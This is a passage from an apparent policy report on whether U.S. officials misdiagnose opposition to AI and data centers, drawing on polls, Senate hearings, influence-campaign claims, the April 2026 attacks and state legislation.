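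Memory may add to the problem. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the *availability heuristic*. Broockman and Skovron suggest that this habit makes vocal constituents more prominent in politicians' minds when they think about their district. An arson attack should be even easier to remember, so officials may overestimate how much of a protest movement is violent. This is an inference, as no study seems to have asked officials to estimate that share and then checked their answers.

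Officials have to deal with violence even when it is rare, and a few attackers may have many sympathizers. But officials are wrong to assume that everyone who opposes a technology shares the aims of the people who attack it.

### The Senate's AI hearings

A hearing can correct these biases, but only if legislators invite and question people they would not otherwise meet. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyzed 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024.

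Of the 21 witnesses listed in Leach's paper, eight spoke for technology companies and another five had past or present ties to the industry. Together they were a majority, but not the overwhelming one that Leach describes. The other eight were academics, representatives of news publishers and broadcasters, and New Hampshire's secretary of state. None of the 21 represented a labor union or a residents' group.

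Leach identifies three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators also expressed:

- **AI will bring enormous benefits.** Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems could not. At a later hearing the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat.
- **AI is inevitable.** Blumenthal said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen."
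- **AI should serve American values.** Senator Chris Coons worried that China was building AI to reinforce Communist Party rule, and wanted to promote AI that strengthened democracy and open markets.

Legislators who believe AI is inevitable can mistake opposition for a refusal to face facts, and those who see AI as part of a national contest can mistake it for disloyalty.

Leach draws a comparison with a dispute that the political theorist Langdon Winner described in 1980, over a mechanical tomato harvester. University of California researchers had developed the machine, and its spread eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. A group representing farmworkers sued university officials for spending tax money on research that helped a few private interests. Many people dismissed the critics as opponents of technology, although the critics were objecting to who had paid for the machine and who gained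 from it.

The hearings show that senators and industry witnesses shared these ideas, but not that the senators got them from the industry. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that nobody could put the AI genie back in its bottle, and William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia used the same image at the third. Senators also heard from the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems. Leach treats the promised benefits largely as hype, but senators who took them seriously were not necessarily misled. Leach also did not examine what senators thought about the public's objections, so the hearings are only indirect evidence of misdiagnosis.

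### Do officials know what people think about AI?

No published study appears to have asked officials to estimate public opinion on AI and compared their estimates with survey results. Surveys of the public already exist. In one from early 2026, 65 percent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026).

The closest research on this question, *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 1,100 local politicians in Canada and 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians most often thought that technology would complement workers, and they favored long-term policies. Citizens were more likely to expect it to replace workers and wanted protection from short-term harm. A politician who expects AI to help workers could easily mistake their fear of losing jobs for ignorance, though the survey did not test this.

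Politicians in communities that earlier automation had affected heavily were more skeptical of the economic benefits. They may learn from what they see around them, or such communities may elect more skeptical people.

Officials are not always more optimistic than the public. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. Forty-eight percent expected AI to reduce jobs in their community, and only 17 percent expected it to increase them. Officials who expected job losses would have had little reason to attribute worries about jobs to ignorance.

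### Error or pretext?

This account has so far assumed that legislators are trying to understand their opponents, but some may already know what opponents want and use a pretext because admitting the real cause would cause them more trouble. If the cause is wages or profits, they may have to confront an employer or a donor. Leach similarly argues that inevitability makes legislating easier because it lets lawmakers ignore problems they would otherwise have to solve.

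Some evidence suggests that donors influence how policy is made. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues gave aides a list of people and groups and asked only how many had led them to a new view of a policy. For half the aides, the list included a group that had donated to their boss's campaign. The difference between the two halves' answers suggests that about 45 percent of aides had changed their thinking after talking to a donor. The sample was small, and the result does not prove that anyone acted in bad faith, because a donor can also have a good argument.

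Politicians may also understand people's worries but see little to gain from raising them. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, in which political messages about AI's economic effects made people less likely to mobilize.

But pretext cannot explain all the errors in the surveys. Many politicians told Broockman and Skovron that most of their constituents disagreed with their party's position when most agreed with it. A politician looking for an excuse would have claimed the voters' support. In a 2011 experiment by Daniel Butler and David Nickerson, state legislators who received figures on opinion in their district became more likely to vote in line with that opinion. Some had evidently not known what their voters wanted.

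Correcting an error does not always have this effect. The Niskanen Center also describes research by Adam Thal, who found that politicians overestimated their constituents' financial struggles and did not change their opinions when they learned the truth.

Four kinds of evidence would help to separate error from pretext in a particular case:

| Evidence | Suggests error | Suggests pretext |
|---|---|---|
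| Private letters, drafts and confidential interviews | Officials name the same cause in private as in public | They name a different cause in private |
| Response to new facts | They change the diagnosis or the law | They keep the law and give a new reason for it |
| Pattern of mistakes | Some mistakes hurt the officials who make them | Every mistake suits them |
| Order of events | They settled on a cause, then a remedy | They settled on the remedy first |

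Private papers are the best of these, because the other three can mislead. For example, an honest official may be too stubborn to accept new facts.

Some officials avoid finding out why people oppose a technology. A minister who refuses an inquiry may be confident of the answer or afraid of it, and readers often can't tell which from the record.

A survey or an inquiry can help an official who has misread the opposition, but one who is using a pretext already knows what it would find. That official is more likely to give way to someone who can block the law, as the Dutch Senate could with smart meters.

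## How do officials explain opposition to AI, and are they right?

American officials know much more about opposition to AI than Parliament knew about the Luddites. The backlash focuses on data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems, and pollsters have asked about them repeatedly since 2025. Officials, investors and commentators have blamed foreign money, public ignorance, selfish neighbors and alarmist campaigners. All of these exist, but none explains why most Americans turned against data centers within a year.

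### A year of falling support

In August 2025, 43 percent of voters said they would support a data center near where they lived and 42 percent said they would oppose it, according to an Embold Research poll for the climate news site Heatmap, reported by Pluribus News (2026). By May 2026, support had fallen to 21 percent and opposition had risen to 71 percent, including 55 percent who were strongly opposed. When Heatmap asked the same question again that August, opposition reached 75 percent, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

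Other pollsters have found lower opposition with different questions. Researchers at the University of Virginia's National Security Institute asked people whether they would "favor or oppose the construction of a new data center" in their local area to support AI, and 65 percent were opposed (*Data Center Opinion Project*, 2026). The figure was 46 percent in an August poll for ITIF, a technology think tank that wants more data centers (*Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development*, 2026). Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* dates from November 23, after the midterm elections.

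The trend is more reliable than any single figure because several pollsters have repeated their own questions. Their reports include the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), Politico's *Poll* (2026) and Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026). The Pew Research Center's figures are from *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026).

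| Pollster and answer | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap: oppose one near home | 42% (August 2025) | 75% (August 2026) |
| Change Research: oppose building them across the country | 14% (March 2025) | 53% (April 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: oppose new ones in their area | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |
| Politico: oppose one within three miles of home | 28% (January 2026) | 50% (October 2026) |
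| Pew: mostly bad for the environment | 39% (January 2026) | 54% (August 2026) |
| Pew: mostly bad for home energy costs | 38% (January 2026) | 50% (August 2026) |
| Pew: mostly bad for quality of life nearby | 30% (January 2026) | 49% (August 2026) |

Opposition crosses party lines. In the Annenberg survey, 69 percent of Democrats, 54 percent of Republicans and 53 percent of independents opposed new data centers in their area. Opposition was highest among adults under 30, at 70 percent. The parties differ more over whether new data centers are bad for the country. In a YouGov survey cited in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026), about 60 percent of Democrats thought they were, compared with 33 percent of Republicans.

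People have voted the same way. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) identified 42 local ballot questions about data centers on November 3, 2026, in 39 places across eight states. The side that wanted to restrict or reject data centers won all 42, with a median of 77.2 percent of the vote. Most of these places had voted for Donald Trump in 2024. In Trenton, Ohio, where Trump took 77 percent of the two-party vote, 79.7 percent of voters chose the restrictive side. The results do not represent the whole country, because such questions tend to reach the ballot where people are already arguing about a project. But they do answer the doubt that people who complain to pollsters might not bother to vote.

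Americans seem more hostile to data centers than people elsewhere. Public First, which ran the ITIF poll, surveyed several countries earlier in 2026 and found substantially less support in the United States. But similar disputes have occurred in Europe. In the Dutch town of Zeewolde, the council approved a very large data center for Meta in December 2021, over objections to its use of farmland and renewable electricity. A party that opposed the data center won the local election three months later, and Meta abandoned the project that summer. Miklian notes that a planned Google data center in Luxembourg stayed suspended for years and became an issue in local politics. The Zeewolde dispute ended before ChatGPT was released, so people can object strongly to a data center without being alarmed about recent AI.

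### Did foreign powers stir it up?

In May 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said of the opposition, "It's not organic and local, some of this is foreign-sourced dark money." In *The theory taking the rich by storm*, Brumfiel (2026) found wealthy technology investors making similar claims, usually about China.

In June, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee claimed there was "strong evidence" that influence campaigns linked to China were partly fueling opposition to data centers (Scott, 2026, *House Republicans Claim China Is Funding Grassroots Opposition To U.S. Data Centers*). The committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, asked the FBI and two presidential advisers for a briefing. In September, two other House chairmen, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, alleged that the Chinese Communist Party was using tax-exempt groups and social media against American data centers, and urged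 the tax authorities to investigate (Nomani and Mizell, 2026, *China 'throwing gasoline on the fire' in AI data centers race*, Fox News).

Foreign actors did take part. OpenAI announced in June that it had banned a group of accounts, probably Chinese, that had used ChatGPT the previous winter to write posts against data centers. The users posed as Americans and complained about energy demand and electricity costs. OpenAI thought a private Chinese company had probably run the accounts for provincial governments. In August the social media company X said it had identified 200,000 accounts from suspected Chinese influence operations. About 200 of them, or one in a thousand, had posted about American AI and energy policy in a way that X considered manipulative.

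There is much less evidence that these accounts changed anyone's mind. OpenAI found that the posts got little attention. Ben Nimmo, who leads its investigations of such campaigns, told reporters that "the debate existed already" and that the company had seen no sign of the operation succeeding. This finding is more credible because OpenAI depends on data centers and would gain if the public saw opponents of data centers as foreign agents.

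The claims about money are harder to assess. The American Energy Institute reported in April that foreign billionaires had given more than $39 million to the movement against AI data centers, according to Power 107's *Poll*. The institute's head, Jason Isaac, concluded that the opposition was not "organic or purely local", as quoted in The Center Square's *Poll* (2026). But donations from foreign billionaires do not by themselves show that a foreign government was involved, and the total does not show how many people the money persuaded.

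In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, the blogger Masley (2026) reviewed the main reports and accepted that a billionaire sympathetic to the Chinese government funds some small American activist groups. Some of these groups now campaign against data centers and have helped block them in one or two places, though Masley points out that many angry residents helped too. He is not defending the protesters' case, since he generally argues that critics exaggerate AI's environmental harm.

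Tax records cast doubt on at least one specific accusation. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and an investor in a giant data center planned for Utah, said his team had found "two cells" there working for the Chinese government. One was a nonprofit called Alliance for a Better Utah, which he linked to millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party. Brumfiel reports that the group's tax records showed revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, roughly what it had received each year for a decade. O'Leary did not respond to requests for comment.

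Timing also counts against foreign influence as the main cause. Change Research found that national support for building data centers fell from 65 percent in March 2025 to 45 percent that December, then to 36 percent in April 2026. More than two-thirds of that drop had happened by the start of the winter in which the accounts OpenAI banned were active. In Virginia, which has more experience with data centers than any other state, support fell from 69 to 35 percent over three years, according to Development Docket (2026). Earlier foreign campaigns may have gone undetected, but nobody has shown that one reached enough people to explain these declines.

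Domestic organizers have probably had more influence. Miklian tracked when counties first restricted data centers and which ones shared an opposition group. Counties restricted data centers more often in the three months after another county with the same group had done so, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance. Groups may well share draft ordinances and advice, but the residents who use this outside help may have objected first.

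Politicians seem to have followed the public rather than led it. In close 2026 races for Congress and governor, almost every television ad that mentioned data centers attacked them. But Anna Greenberg, a Democratic pollster, called the movement "bottom up", and *American opposition to AI grows* (Alexander, 2026) describes how a Virginia state legislator learned about the anger from residents.

Foreign actors therefore did take part, but there is almost no evidence that they caused the backlash. Burgum's remark combined the two claims. Guthrie's request for a briefing was a reasonable way to test whether foreign actors had taken part, and his committee said only that foreign campaigns were part of the cause. By September, however, officials had OpenAI's findings and a year of polls, so anyone who still used foreign influence to explain the whole backlash was misdiagnosing it. As in 1812, there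 was evidence that some people had organized but not that they had started the dispute.

### What do people get wrong?

The ignorance explanation has a stronger basis. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Panic! At the Data Center* argues that hostility to data centers rests mostly on "misinformation and social panic", since northern Virginia has lived with them for decades. Few people say they know a lot about data centers, according to CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area*, and some common beliefs about them are wrong, or were until recently.

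Electricity bills are the clearest example. In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) estimate that doubling a state's data center capacity lowered household electricity prices by 3.5 percent between 2015 and 2024, with a plausible range of about 1 to 12 percent. A simple comparison of states could mislead, because developers may choose places where they expect cheap power. To address this, the economists used a 1947 federal highway plan. Data centers need fiber-optic cables, which often follow interstate highways, so states with more planned highway attracted more data centers for reasons unrelated to today's power prices.

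This can happen because much of an electricity bill pays for power plants and lines that cost the same no matter how much power people use, and a large new customer helps pay for them. In Virginia, where data centers use more than a fifth of the electricity, household prices rose at about the average rate.

The estimate may be off because highways affect a state's economy in many ways, and the economists could adjust for only some of them, such as population and economic output. State averages can also hide increases in particular towns. Two of the three economists work for the Electric Power Research Institute, which gets much of its funding from electric utilities. The economists also warn that the effect could reverse, because gas turbines and transformers are in short supply and new power plants have become more expensive.

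Data centers probably haven't raised household electricity bills across the country so far, but Texans who expect them to raise bills may be right. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen in Texas if developers completed 371 announced projects by 2030. In one representative case, households paid 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. About two-thirds of the increase came from higher wholesale prices. New gas plants near the data centers cut the increase to 0.92 cents. The effect will also be smaller if developers drop many of the projects.

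Beliefs about data centers' water use are also partly right. American data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, three times as much as in 2014, according to Fortune (2026). That is a small amount nationally, since U.S. public water systems withdraw more every day. Privette, Cai and colleagues, in *Data Center Expansion in Virginia*, likewise found that data centers account for a relatively small share of the state's withdrawals. But they also describe demand as increasingly concentrated, which matters because a town with a limited supply cannot use water from the other side of the state.

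Critics have a stronger case about jobs. Garimella (2026) points out in *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash* that a campus the size of a shopping mall may employ only a few hundred technicians and guards once construction ends. Tax revenue varies much more. Loudoun County, the center of Virginia's data center industry, cut its property tax by 30 percent with help from the industry's tax revenue, while other places have given much of the revenue away in tax breaks. In Pew's August survey, only 24 percent of people thought data centers were mostly bad for local jobs, and 21 percent thought they were mostly bad for tax revenue, so most opponents don't deny that there are economic benefits.

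### Would better information help?

People who have heard more about data centers tend to view them more negatively. Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers’ impact are more negative* (2026) found that in January 2026, 67 percent of those who had heard a lot said data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42 percent of those who had heard a little. This is evidence against the simplest version of the deficit model. But some people who have heard a lot may have heard false claims, and opponents may follow the news more closely because they are already worried.

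Facts about energy bills could change some minds. In a poll described by E&E News, support for a local data center halved when people imagined their monthly energy bill rising by $10. The increase that Zhou and colleagues modeled for Texas would exceed that for many homes. A believable promise that bills would not rise might therefore win back some support, but it might not be enough. In a survey for Harvard's Salata Institute, people's expectations about quality of life in their community affected support more than any other single factor.

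People would also have to trust whoever makes the promise. In March 2026 seven large technology companies signed a White House pledge meant to protect households from higher bills. Opposition in Heatmap's poll still rose from 51 percent in February to 71 percent in May. Many people may not have heard of the pledge, so this is weak evidence that it failed. But Garimella, drawing on reporting by the journalist Jasmine Sun, describes residents who refused to believe what companies said about cooling, jobs or taxes. European officials faced similar distrust over GM food, and information about genetics could not fix it.

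None of these polls gave people accurate figures and then asked for their opinion again, so they cannot show how much accurate information would change people's views. According to TechRadar (2026), President Trump has said that communities that refuse data centers are choosing poverty. The polls suggest that this argument is incomplete. It assumes residents have overlooked the money, when many may have noticed it and concluded that it would go to someone else.

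### Neighbors and everyone else

If local selfishness explained the backlash, people would support building data centers elsewhere in the country. In early 2025, two-thirds of voters supported building them nationally, but by April 2026 more voters opposed this than supported it. Support is still lowest for sites close to home, so distance matters, but it doesn't account for the opposition to building them nationally.

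A comparison of counties also shows that nearby projects explain only part of the opposition to data centers. Miklian found that 27 percent of counties with a recorded data center project had restricted data centers, compared with 10 percent of counties without one. But most counties have no recorded project, and they made up 256 of the 445 counties with restrictions. Residents there had no particular local project to oppose, and officials may have expected a developer to arrive or copied a neighboring county.

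Opponents do not reject every kind of construction either. ITIF and Public First asked about ten types of local development, and more people supported than opposed nine of them. Warehouses had 44 percent in favor and 23 percent against, and even power plants and other electrical infrastructure had slightly more supporters than opponents. Data centers were the exception, with 26 percent in favor and 46 percent against. Asked about land with no other viable use, 49 percent would rather leave it empty than have a data center on it, and 33 percent would choose the data center. A Gallup poll found that people would also rather live near a nuclear power plant than a data center.

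The *Climate Power GSG Data Center Survey Memo* (2026), which Global Strategy Group wrote for a clean energy advocacy group, reports serious "NIMBY" (not in my backyard) concerns. It also reports that voters were much more open to a local data center if it was powered by wind and solar. People who refuse any local burden would not care where the electricity came from.

### Are data centers a proxy for AI?

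Some officials blame campaigners who warn that AI is dangerous. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused the AI company Anthropic of fear-mongering to get regulation that suited it. Groups worried about AI safety have lobbied and run campaigns, but no poll seems to measure how many people they have reached, and their warnings do not explain the rise in opposition during 2026.

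The best evidence on whether a campaign of alarm about AI caused the opposition to data centers comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Between the spring and summer of 2026, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points, while the share of people who expected AI to harm the country barely changed, from 42 to 39 percent. If such a campaign had caused the increase, that share should have risen too. Heavy AI users were also more optimistic about AI's effects than nonusers, yet 60 percent of them opposed a local data center, compared with 64 percent of nonusers.

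People also give more practical reasons. In a July 2026 Fox News poll described by Alexander, opponents mentioned energy and water most often, and far more often than they mentioned dislike of AI. In the University of Virginia's June survey, "water" and "power" were the most common words in opponents' explanations, among both Republicans and Democrats.

But people's stated reasons can be incomplete. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes an experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. The researchers concluded that people weighed the advantages and disadvantages of the other facilities, but judged the whole AI industry when they considered a data center. The ITIF poll also found less support for data centers when they were for AI. In that poll, 42 percent favored building more data centers in the country for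 online banking, video and photo storage, and 24 percent were against. For data centers that train AI models, 31 percent were in favor and 33 percent against.

In an experiment, Change Research told some voters that data centers power technologies such as AI, and told others only that they store information and process data. National opposition was 55 percent in the first group and 51 percent in the second, and views of local sites were almost the same. Mentioning AI probably made little difference because most people already associated data centers with it by 2026. This is consistent with the ITIF result, since the ITIF question named a different use and so probably made people less likely to think of AI.

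Data centers are partly a proxy for AI, and distrust of AI helps explain why people dislike them more than warehouses. It cannot explain the sudden increase in opposition in 2026, because views of AI hardly changed. Garimella suggests that people have finally found a way to stop something the technology industry wants, because companies need land and permits from local governments. This would fit the evidence, since people who had disliked AI for years could start opposing data centers once they saw others succeed. It would be hard to prove without interviewing the same people over time.

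### What opponents ask for

Many opponents want a say before officials make a deal. In Waterloo, Iowa, residents pressed for a pause after learning that the city had already offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar. The city council in Birmingham, Alabama, approved a 180-day pause in March 2026 to write rules with public input. Companies often negotiate in private before announcing a project. In 15 counties where Miklian found the date of a hearing or vote in local news reports, residents typically had 12 days' notice.

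Other opponents want protection from the costs or a fairer share of the money. In Oregon, nearly 75 percent of voters opposed tax breaks for data centers, and two-thirds supported a temporary ban on new AI data centers (VanderHart, 2026). Residents also complain that companies take land and power but create few permanent jobs.

Some demands concern AI companies more than their data centers. In the Annenberg survey, most people, including 58 percent of Republicans, again said the government had done too little to regulate AI. People were most pessimistic about AI's effects on privacy, children's safety online and jobs. A local council can do little about any of these, so opposing a data center may be the closest residents can come to voting on them.

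Safety rules might reduce the opposition. In the AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), 57 percent of likely voters wanted to keep out a data center with no AI-specific rules, but only 38 percent did when it came with safety guardrails. The institute campaigns for stronger AI policy, and offering a choice between guardrails and no rules encourages people to prefer guardrails. The result shows that people care about safety when someone raises it, but not that safety was why they went to a hearing.

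These demands can conflict. A pause satisfies residents who want time but not those who want no data center at all. Birmingham's pause exempted two projects already seeking permits, so it did not help people trying to stop them. Lower electricity bills would not reassure someone worried about AI's effects on children.

In October 2026 President Trump proposed that developers pay a "dividend" to local communities, and said that unpopular data centers had become popular after financial deals. Offering communities money is a better response to complaints about who benefits than accusing opponents of choosing poverty. But Garimella notes that large offers can make residents suspect that a company is hiding something. The University of Virginia researchers asked people who did not support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, and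 22 percent wanted more than $1 million. Paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost about $240 million.

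## Are lawmakers overcriminalizing or overregulating in response to AI?

In 1812 Parliament responded to attacks on machines by creating a new capital crime. American lawmakers have so far responded to opposition to AI mostly with rules for data centers. They have hardly changed the criminal law, even though two attacks in April 2026 could have prompted them to. Some police intelligence offices have gone further than lawmakers by treating ordinary criticism of data centers as a warning sign of extremism.

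### The attacks of April 2026

Shortly before 1 a.m. on April 6, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, a city-county councilor in Indianapolis, according to Mirror Indy. Gibson and his 8-year-old son were inside but unhurt. A note on the doorstep read "No Data Centers". Gibson had backed a data center in his district, which a city commission had approved a few days earlier, WRTV reported. Police called the shooting "an isolated, targeted incident", and the FBI joined the investigation. Police had not identified a suspect at that point, according to CBS News, and no arrest seems to have followed.

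Four days later a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and set a gate on fire. Within an hour a man struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. According to security staff, he said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt, and police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. They found kerosene, incendiary devices and a document about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction".

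Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that the state charges against the suspect include two counts of attempted murder and one of attempted arson, and carry penalties from 19 years to life in prison. Federal prosecutors also charged him with possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10 years, and damaging property with explosives, which carries up to 20.

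Craig Missakian, the federal prosecutor, said the authorities would treat the attack as "an act of domestic terrorism". Federal law defines domestic terrorism but has no general offense of that name, so the label did not add a charge. A judge could still impose a longer sentence if prosecutors prove a terrorist purpose.

Groups that warn about AI's dangers condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said violence and intimidation had no place in the debate. PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful systems, said Moreno-Gama had no role in the group. He had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence.

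Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had been in a mental health crisis and that prosecutors had charged him excessively (San Mateo Daily Journal, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*). In June police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, and thought she might be an accomplice (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). In July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19. Ward said then that Moreno-Gama had been in acute psychosis during the attack (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*). There is no sign of a verdict yet.

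Prosecuting these attacks is not overcriminalization. Arson and attempted murder were crimes before the backlash against AI, and the law punishes them whatever the attacker thinks about technology. Ward objects to how prosecutors used the law in one case. A court can test that objection by asking whether Moreno-Gama meant to kill anyone and whether psychosis affected his intent. The existing penalties are severe, so the case gives legislators little reason to add new ones.

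### Has anyone created new crimes?

As of early December 2026, no American legislature appears to have created an offense aimed at peaceful opponents of AI or data centers. The closest laws are state statutes that punish trespassing more heavily at "critical infrastructure" such as pipelines and power plants. If a state added data centers to that category, people who held a sit-in at a construction site could face much heavier penalties than ordinary trespassers.

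Louisiana widened its law twice in 2026. The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 1033* (2026) added government buildings, military bases, and oil and gas exploration equipment. The additions do not name data centers, although a parallel list in the same Act includes "data network internet facilities", which a prosecutor might try to stretch to cover them. The Legislature's *House Bill No. 429* (2026) added oil fields, drinking-water systems and sewage plants. It also lets unauthorized entry and theft at oil fields count as terrorism if the offender has the required intent. It seems aimed mainly at oil-field theft, and it took effect on August 1, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2026).

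The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3093* would make it a felony to damage critical infrastructure, even if the damage was less than $500. But prosecutors charging trespass under the bill would have to prove that the person intended to damage or tamper with the site. That requirement would protect most peaceful protesters, whether or not the law covered data centers.

Years before the current backlash, Wyoming's legislature passed a bill that raised the penalties for trespassing on or impeding infrastructure, including data centers, and allowed fines of up to $100,000 for organizations that sponsored such actions. Associated Press' *Critical Infrastructure Bill Passes Wyoming Legislature* notes that opponents feared it would stop peaceful protest. Governor Matt Mead vetoed it in 2018. The bill could fairly be called overcriminalization, because it would have covered people who impeded a facility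 without damaging it and groups that only supported them.

After investors warned of terrorism against data centers, Representative Matt Van Epps of Tennessee proposed a bill in Congress that would let private owners of critical infrastructure use anti-drone technology, the Daily Caller News Foundation reports. Senator Tom Cotton, who backs a Senate version, said owners could act only against a "credible threat". The bill would not make protest a crime, but residents sometimes use drones to film construction sites, so its effect on them would depend heavily on who decides which threats are credible.

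### Police monitoring of critics

In December 2025 the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion center based in the Philadelphia police department, sent a bulletin to police agencies around the country. Fusion centers are offices where local, state and federal agencies share intelligence. The center's analysts wrote that violent extremists were probably interested in attacking AI data centers, but acknowledged they had no specific information about plans to attack any in the area.

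The analysts listed signs that the threat might be growing. The Intercept obtained the bulletin and reported in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (2026) that these signs included small acts of vandalism, but also "disruptive First Amendment activity", calls for boycotts or protests, and "extensive criticism of higher utility bills". A police spokesperson replied that the center respects lawful protest and that its assessments are not meant to treat protected speech as criminal. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the bulletin was an attempt to "demonize community opposition".

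People did turn violent four months later, and the analysts had also found posts about arson and sabotage, which police have good reason to read. But a warning sign is useful only if it is more common among people who go on to commit violence than among everyone else. Complaints about utility bills are so common that they barely help identify who is dangerous, and they would not have led police to Moreno-Gama, whose document was about human extinction.

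Other agencies have taken a similar approach. In May 2026 the magazine WIRED reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and fusion centers, some of which warned of "anti-tech extremism". Information for Practice's *US Law Enforcement Warns of ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Hatred Grows* quotes WIRED saying the effort followed a presidential memorandum, NSPM-7. The documents listed monitoring AI data centers among "suspicious activities", according to Android Authority's *Anti-AI activism might land you on a law enforcement watchlist* (2026). That description could fit someone planning an attack or a neighbor measuring noise before a council meeting. 404 Media reported that police have also circulated briefings on opponents of Flock license-plate cameras, and that these mentioned vandalism alongside a week of public meetings and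 protests.

Reading public posts follows from the conspiracy explanation. It isn't overcriminalization, because it doesn't punish anyone, but it could discourage people from speaking at hearings, where officials might learn their objections. Governor Ed Rendell apologized for something similar in 2010, after Pennsylvania's homeland security office paid a private firm for reports on activist groups, including opponents of fracking.

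Most of the opposition to Gibson in Indianapolis has been peaceful. In April, organizers with the Black Church Coalition warned that he and other councilors who seemed to go against residents' wishes on data centers could expect opposition at the next election. By December, data centers were motivating campaigns against sitting councilors, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026).

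### From incentives to restrictions

State legislatures have responded to the peaceful opposition by changing what they offer data centers and what they ask of them. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (2026), the policy analyst Tim Bernard compares bills from the years up to the summer of 2025 with bills from the legislative sessions that ended in 2026.

| | Earlier bills | 2026 sessions |
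|---|---|---|
| Bills reviewed | 308 | 473 |
| Bills to create or increase incentives | About 98 (32%) | About 54 (11%) |

Nearly 90 percent of the newer bills were meant to address or investigate problems that data centers cause, or were at least less favorable to the centers. Even some of the remaining incentives were for reducing harm, for example by capturing waste heat.

Most bills never become law, so enacted measures are a better guide to what legislatures were willing to do. By the end of July 2026, legislatures had adopted 47, of which 16 imposed new regulations and nine cut back existing incentives. Another 12 involved collecting data or commissioning a study. Only two increased incentives, both from April 2025. The change is too large for a few disputed classifications to explain, although Bernard tracks these bills for an environmental justice group and deciding what counts as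 an incentive takes some judgment.

Tax incentives for data centers had become expensive. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, estimated that Georgia would lose $2.5 billion in tax revenue in fiscal 2026 and that Virginia lost $1.94 billion the year before (GlobeSt, 2026). Cutting the incentives responds directly to residents who think the money from data centers goes to someone else.

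### Matching laws to complaints

Birmingham's 180-day pause addresses the complaint that officials make deals before residents hear about them. Like Cambridge's halt on gene splicing, it had a deadline and a purpose. The rules written during a pause might lower electricity bills or create jobs, though the pause itself cannot.

Oklahoma's Data Center Customer Ratepayer Protection Act, which the governor approved in May, requires a data center with a peak demand of 75 megawatts or more to pay the full cost of its utility service, according to ION Analytics. This should stop a utility from building a power line for one large customer and charging everyone else for it. It may not stop data centers from raising the wholesale price of power, which was the larger problem in Zhou and colleagues' model of Texas. Requiring data centers to bring new power supplies would do more to limit wholesale price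 increases.

Congress has tried to address the same complaint. The Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make data centers pay for grid upgrades, passed the House 417 to 3 (Hale, 2026, *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*). On September 17 Republicans tried to pass it quickly in the Senate, which works only if no senator objects. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, blocked it because he thought it did not go far enough, and proposed an alternative (CBS News, *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*). Both parties accepted that people were worried about their electricity bills but disagreed about the remedy. In the meantime, households have the White House pledge, which MultiState contrasts with state laws that have "legal force behind them".

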